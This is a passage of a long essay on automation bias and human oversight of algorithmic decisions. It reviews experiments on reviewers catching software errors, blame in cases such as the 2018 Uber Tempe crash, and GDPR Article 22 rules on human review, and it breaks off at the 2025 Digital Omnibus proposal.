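*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had the computer aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

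The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students with only their instruments missed 0.18. Psychologists call this an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

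Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84. But the aid made them worse at the events where they were supposed to be the safeguard. The students were earning course credit and had a joystick to attend to, so their miss rates are weak evidence of how many errors a caseworker would miss.

Professionals can do just as badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures probably don't carry over to a working clinic, because a system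 that errs in 12 of 40 cases is unusually poor and the radiologists had just seen it get ten in a row right.

*Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians were much harder to mislead. They accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Results vary so widely between studies that a single figure for how often humans catch errors would mean little.

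### Risk scores

A good reader can find the right answer in a mammogram, but many automated decisions rest on predictions, which a reviewer can't check against a known answer. Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use such predictions in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 online participants to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants, and some also saw a score from a statistical model.

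Green and Chen rewarded each estimate with 1 − (prediction − outcome)². Someone who predicted a 30% risk for a defendant who then caused no trouble (an outcome of 0) would earn 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

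Participants predicted more accurately with the score than without it, but their changes to it made the predictions less accurate than the score alone. They couldn't tell how accurate the score had been on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do. They raised the risk above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, mostly because they gave extra weight to things like prior convictions, which the score had already counted.

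The participants were laypeople who saw the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, so they had almost nothing to add. The experiment is therefore a fair test of second-guessing a prediction, but a poor guide to how a caseworker would do, since a caseworker can phone someone and learn something the software doesn't know.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that compared how far people followed the same advice when it came from an algorithm and when it came from a human expert. The researchers found no greater deference to the algorithm, including in the third experiment, which had 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the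 Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently exposed discrimination by an algorithm, had made the civil servants more careful.

This finding suggests that some of what people call automation bias is a general readiness to accept advice, which replacing the software with a human adviser would not fix. It does not show how many errors reviewers catch, because a civil servant who trusts software exactly as much as a colleague may still approve a wrong refusal.

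### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a technical fault as a natural experiment. For a time the software displayed some wrong scores because it miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, in a dataset of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

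Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were mostly sound, since social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the underrated cases that screeners investigated, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have had the highest risk label, screeners were about equally likely to investigate it whatever the displayed score.

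Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. The software labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Screeners still closed 34% of all the cases with this label, and 43% of those labelled by mistake. So they were only slightly better than chance at telling wrong labels from right ones, and they accepted most of the wrong ones. A screener who closed a correctly labelled case hadn't necessarily mistaken the label for an error, because the county expected screeners to consider more than the score.

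The screeners did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why they resisted its errors. They could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the score didn't reflect it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether screeners hired after it arrived would do as well.

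The study has limits. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the "correct" score is the model's own estimate from the right inputs rather than the truth about a child. The researchers also couldn't vary the working conditions to find out which ones mattered. But the study's subjects were trained staff making decisions with serious consequences, which is closer to the work of a benefits office than the laboratory experiments were.

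### Trials with language models

Language models write fluent reasons even for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

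The score averages all six cases, but only three had errors, so the loss on those three was probably well over 14 points. However, the comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial shows how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they do worse than doctors with no AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes a wrong answer persuasive. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

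In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, a citation seems to reassure the reader even when the answer is wrong.

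The study's counts also imply that CORA's answers were right about 87% of the time. So although the doctors resisted most of the errors they were in a position to catch, they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

Two trials of image-analysis tools in pathology gave contrasting results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 readings by pathologists assisted by a model. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Twelve out of 120 isn't quite a failure rate, because a wrong prediction can mislead only a pathologist who would otherwise have been right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560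 assessments (about 7%), more than twice the rate in the CORA experiment. They used correct advice to fix their own mistakes in only 29 assessments.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics. Researchers compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with the notes of doctors whose patients hadn't, and could not tell the two sets apart. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed its errors.

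### Green's claim that people cannot do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the risk-score experiments, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and the manuals of two kinds of risk-assessment tool. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research finds people unable to perform any of these kinds of oversight reliably.

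The restriction on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to criticize, because an agency can get around it by having a person approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them. Human discretion also works less well than its supporters assume. Green cites London police officers who trusted a live facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges make the opposite mistake and often override recommendations to release defendants. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

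Green finds that meaningful involvement usually has three requirements: reviewers must have the authority to override the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Many reviewers already have this authority but use it badly. Explanations meant to help them understand the system often make them trust wrong outputs more. People also give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

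Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green considers judging a prediction harder than making one.

Much of the later evidence supports him. Doctors using CORA did worse than CORA alone, and an earlier trial found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

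But Green's argument is strongest for predictions made from information the machine already has. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish these predictions from diagnostic tasks, where a person can in principle find the right answer. The refused claimant's case is diagnostic, because a caseworker can discover the misreported pay with one phone call. A reviewer can catch such errors even if she is less accurate than the system on average, as long as she has information the system lacks and recognizes when it matters.

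It's also hard to say how many of the judges' individual overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The overrides did keep more people in jail than the reformers had intended, and the racial disparities are a serious finding.

Green mentions the Allegheny study only briefly and contrasts it with a study in which a system's errors made experts less accurate. Both results can be true, since the Allegheny screeners also went along with many wrong scores. His definition of oversight covers only a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. It leaves out a supervisor who notices a sudden jump in refusals and stops the run, and the experiments on individual cases don't show how well supervisors do this.

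Green concedes that better design could improve oversight, and he calls the extent of the improvement an open empirical question. It is therefore too strong to say in general that reviewers cannot catch a machine's errors. A narrower claim fits the experiments better: reviewers cannot be relied on to catch errors in a particular task without evidence that they can do so. This claim still undermines most of the 41 policies, which rarely cite such evidence. Green also argues that these policies shift blame onto front-line staff and that agencies should have to justify an algorithm publicly before using it, but neither argument depends on the stronger claim.

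### Time, practice and skill

Many reviewers at work don't have time to look at each case, as participants in experiments usually do. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments.

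At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate must have been close to zero. This kind of review neither creates nor corrects errors. In the example with 1,000 decisions, all 50 wrong ones would go out with a doctor's signature.

Reviewers may still miss errors when given somewhat more time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops didn't measure how many errors they caught. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure and found that pathologists gave in to wrong advice about as often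 with a time limit as without one, but that their estimates were further from the truth with the limit.

Giving reviewers more time can't make up for skills they have lost. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. Operators who no longer do the routine work lose practice and have less sense of what the system is doing when they have to take over. Bainbridge also pointed out that people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. For both reasons, operators are likely to be less prepared for a failure when the automation is more reliable.

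For decades there was little direct evidence in medicine that using automation erodes skill. Then Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

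The study of 1,443 patients was observational, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the software's prompts, which could be easier to reverse. Whether they lost skill or attention, patients examined while the system is down would still get a less reliable examination.

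The same risk affects every fallback procedure that relies on staff to take over. A benefits agency may plan to process claims by hand if its software fails. But if its caseworkers have spent five years only approving the software's outputs, it may have nobody left who can work out an entitlement from the rules. An appeals officer promoted from among those caseworkers will also lack that skill.

### Which remedies work

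Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer has produced some of the best results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting a risk score, plus a condition with no score, on 1,156 people making predictions about defendants and 732 making predictions about loan applicants. In both settings, participants who made their own prediction first and then revised it after seeing the score were the most accurate. Showing people the actual outcome after each prediction, which was meant to train them, did not reliably help. None of the five presentations led participants to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it wasn't.

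So judging first improves average results without making people good at spotting errors. The doctors in Chanda's study also answered first, but still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake. The order may matter less with language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

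Teaching people about automation bias helps with some errors. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students who had only learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those taught specifically about automation bias followed 2.59. Telling students that they must check every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction or adding a second person. None of these measures, including the training, reduced the number of events students missed that the aid failed to report.

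This should worry any agency whose safeguard is a written instruction or a second signature. General education about AI doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

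Explanations often fail to help reviewers catch a machine's errors. AI Consilium cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. A reviewer who finds an explanation of the machine's reasoning plausible may stop looking at the case itself.

Software can help reviewers more when it points them to the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether creditors had met the legal requirements for winning a case that the debtor had not contested. An assistant that cited the relevant passages in the file raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt. The citations made checking easier because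 reviewers could read the cited documents and compare them with the claim. People can still misread a source, as the CORA experiment showed.

Warnings about particular outputs showed promise in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the method relies partly on machines to catch errors and would help less with mistakes that all the models tend to make.

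De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the screeners' success to more basic conditions: access to the original records, time to read them, and experience of doing the job unaided. The researchers could not test these conditions separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. The conditions also cost more than a traffic light, because an agency has to pay for slower reviews and let some staff keep deciding cases without the software.

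## Who is blamed when a person signs off a machine's decision?

Suppose the caseworker doesn't ring the woman's old employer before approving the decision to refuse her. Because the caseworker signed the letter, the agency can blame her for the mistake, even though it allowed her only a minute per case. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names people in this position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator gets the blame for something they had little control over, while the technology keeps its good name, even if nobody intended this.

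One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off the emergency cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

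In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have saved. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the software work together, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

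Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction, apart from patients' reports of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern in how the public assigns blame, so they can't show how common that pattern is.

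### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to apply emergency braking if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the driver to act.

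Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

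Uber had removed other protections, which made her attention matter more. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and logged events. Uber then gave the logging to the driver as well, which let it run more cars. It reasoned that a new tablet had made the logging easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking. Uber disabled it while Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they may overstate how well the braking would have worked.

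Uber had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. It knew that drivers used their phones, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times.

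The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The board does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages cases.

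Local prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to another county, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a short letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She sent the case back and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

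Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, which avoided a possible court precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). Because of the settlement and the plea, neither dispute reached a trial that could have examined Uber's choices in detail.

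Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, whereas a caseworker with a minute per claim often cannot do hers. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also called one of her long looks away from the road deliberate. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company closed its Tempe operation. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges, even though Uber had removed the protections that could have made up for her lapse.

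### Do oversight rules shift the blame?

Green, whose survey of 41 policies questioned whether reviewers can catch errors, makes a second argument about what happens when they can't. He thinks that rules requiring human oversight legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors.
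2. The promise of human review persuades officials, courts and the public to accept algorithms that they would otherwise reject or want improved.
3. When one of these algorithms does harm, front-line staff get the blame.
4. The harm usually results from choices that agency leaders and vendors made.

The experiments support the first premise for many tasks, but not all. The argument about blame doesn't depend on that premise, because Green believes leaders would escape responsibility even if reviewers were good at their job.

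For the second premise, Green relies partly on *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed it because judges kept their discretion, and it required a list of concerns to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined whether it was good enough to do so.

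In this case, human discretion clearly helped a court approve a tool it distrusted. But the second premise is plausible rather than proven, because we don't know whether the court would have rejected COMPAS without that discretion, and Green doesn't compare places that have oversight rules with places that don't.

Green also says that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. This is good advice for a tool that makes mistakes of every kind, but it seems too strict for software that handles most claims well and sometimes lacks a fact a caseworker could get by phone.

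The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline.

In Robodebt, however, the court found against the government rather than the staff who were supposed to check the debt notices. Elish's comparison with the Therac-25 may help explain the difference. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. Errors in benefits tend to emerge slowly and in large numbers, which makes it harder to blame them on one careless employee. A caseworker could still lose her job over a single wrong refusal that was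 noticed on its own.

The fourth premise has the best support in these cases. Front-line staff did not choose Robodebt's averaging formula, Detroit's facial recognition system or Uber's switch to one driver. But a worker can still make things worse, for example by ignoring an obvious mistake she had time to correct.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend Green's argument to the language used to promote these systems. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase makes sense for a remotely supervised robot, which sends sensor data to an operator and receives instructions for its motors back. Software that scores benefit claims has no such circuit, so calling the caseworker "in the loop" doesn't tell us what she can see, when she can step in or whether doing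 so makes any difference. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing.

The paper also argues that the law can reward such claims. For example, an organisation can try to avoid the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions by pointing to a human reviewer. The paper's other example, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, is weaker. The directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, but the EU withdrew the proposal, so that incentive never took effect. The paper is conceptual, and the surveys and workplace observations it proposes have yet to be carried out. It identifies a motive for humanwashing but doesn't measure how often organisations act on it.

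### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Philosophical work on this subject began with the opposite worry, that nobody might be to blame. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it would be wrong to hold either responsible for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict its future behaviour, even in principle. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. One way people fill this gap is by blaming whoever was closest, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

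Automated benefit decisions leave a smaller gap in responsibility than this argument implies. Robodebt used a fixed formula, so officials could have worked out in advance whom it would wrongly accuse. Even when software does learn, and an agency cannot predict which claims the software will get wrong, the agency can estimate how many by testing a sample. It is then responsible for choosing to use software with that error rate. Uber could not have foreseen this particular death, but it put a person in the car because it knew its software was unfinished.

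Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what would keep people responsible for such machines. "Meaningful human control" was originally a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains it as the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven give two conditions:

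- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

A caseworker who approves 400 scores in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The agency's reason for having the benefit is to pay people who qualify, and the relevant fact in the refused woman's case is her employer's reporting mistake. The software has only the tax record, and the caseworker can't discover the mistake in 72 seconds, so the process fails the tracking condition. It could meet the condition without a person approving every claim if, for example, the software held any claim with conflicting income records until someone had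 contacted the employer.

Her signature alone doesn't meet the tracing condition either, because she may not know what goes into the score or how often it is wrong. The outcome might instead trace back to the manager who bought the software, if that manager understood its limits and accepted responsibility for using it. But the manager may understand only the benefit rules, and the vendor's engineers only the model. Then nobody may meet the condition, even if several people have signed.

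The Tempe crash illustrates a weakness in the tracing condition. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training and knew she was there to take over if the software failed, so the outcome arguably traces back to her. The condition requires only one responsible person, who may be the person Elish would call a moral crumple zone, and it doesn't specify how much responsibility belongs to everyone else.

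### The case for a named decision-maker

Even if all of this is true, there is a case for putting a person's name on the refusal. Elish herself thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. A tribunal can ask the caseworker what she looked at, how long she spent and whether anyone discouraged her from overriding the score. Her answers may be the best evidence against her managers. If the software sent the refusal automatically and nobody had approved its use for such cases, the tribunal might have no one to question.

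A person can also show mercy. Suppose the woman missed a deadline because she was in hospital, and the rules let staff excuse a late claim for good reason. A caseworker can recognise a good reason that the programmers never thought of. Green criticises oversight rules but accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. He also warns that discretion lets officials treat similar people differently, and he sees no objectively correct balance between discretion and fixed rules.

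These are good arguments for having a human decision-maker, but they hold only if the person actually made a decision. A caseworker who spent 72 seconds on a claim can tell the tribunal little beyond the score, and she may have thought of any fuller reasons afterwards. She also can't show mercy if her manager forbids overrides. And although the tribunal needs somebody to question, it doesn't have to question only her. It could also call the manager who decided how many claims she had to approve.

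### Who answers for what

A fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask what each person could have done differently.

| Person | What they control | What to ask after a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | How she uses the time and information she has | Did she ignore a problem that she could see and had the power to correct? |
| Manager | Workload, targets and freedom to override | How long does a proper check take, and did staff have that long? |
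| Head of the agency | Whether to use the software, and for which decisions | What evidence was there that reviewers could catch its errors? |
| Vendor | How the software works and what it shows reviewers | Did the company disclose the errors it knew about? |

If the caseworker had both income figures on her screen and plenty of time to check them, she should answer for approving the refusal. If she had only 72 seconds, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace. More than one party can be fully at fault. Vasquez was at fault for looking away and Uber for sending drivers out alone with little supervision, and neither failure excuses the other.

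Outsiders can easily find the caseworker because her name is on the decision, but they may struggle to find out who set her targets or chose the software. Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it would help, because a tribunal could then question the official who signed the justification as well as the caseworker.

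## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

A tribunal can judge whether the caseworker did her job only if somebody has defined the job. Several laws now do this, at least partly. They differ on when a person has to take part in a decision, what that person has to be able to do, and what someone like the refused woman can demand from the organisation that made the decision.

Many of these laws distinguish decisions that a computer makes alone from decisions in which a person takes part. An organisation has fewer duties under them, or none, when a person takes part. Its duties therefore depend on how much a reviewer has to do before the law treats the decision as hers.

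### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated processing and that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Rijo notes that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The kind of software makes no difference, so the article would cover a fixed formula such as Robodebt's as well as a machine-learning model.

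Organisations may make these decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has explicitly consented

A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. A benefits agency is more likely to rely on a law that authorises its software. That law must include suitable measures to protect claimants, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so a refused claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on her country's legislation. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as many disability claims do, the agency also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

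Other articles of the GDPR entitle her to know that software made the decision and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must put that claim to the regulator or court rather than simply refuse to explain. A useful explanation for the woman would be that the software compared two income figures for the same month and refused her because they differed. She would then know to ring her old employer, which she probably wouldn't learn from a page of source code.

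### How much review is enough

The EU's data protection authorities acted early to stop organisations from getting around the word "solely". Their 2017 guidelines, revised in 2018, required human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody objects. Countries had disagreed on this point under the 1995 directive.

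Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but in 2023 two courts took a similarly strict view of decisions that organisations described as human. The better known case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it had not decided anything, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

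In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to give the applicant a proper explanation, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the score worked. Article 22 still applies to the credit bureau even when a loan officer signs every refusal, if she almost always follows the score. By the same reasoning, a tax office that sends mismatch warnings to a benefits agency could be making automated decisions about claimants it never deals with.

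Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the role of human reviewers more directly. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because its software had flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases before it acted. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and noted that the drivers had never had a chance to talk to the staff. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles to make decisions about drivers.

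These drivers had to argue for more than two years about whether anyone had really reviewed their cases. They had also used their right to see their own data. According to Rijo, this is how most people discover that software made a decision about them.

Neither ruling gives agencies a figure or checklist to apply to their own staff. A caseworker who has 72 seconds per claim and never opens a file would probably fail the Amsterdam court's test. One who spends ten minutes on each claim but has never seen a colleague override the software is harder to classify. A low override rate doesn't show that the review is inadequate, because even a good reviewer would rarely overrule software that is nearly always right.

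### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The new text would turn the article's right "not to be subject" to automated decisions into a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

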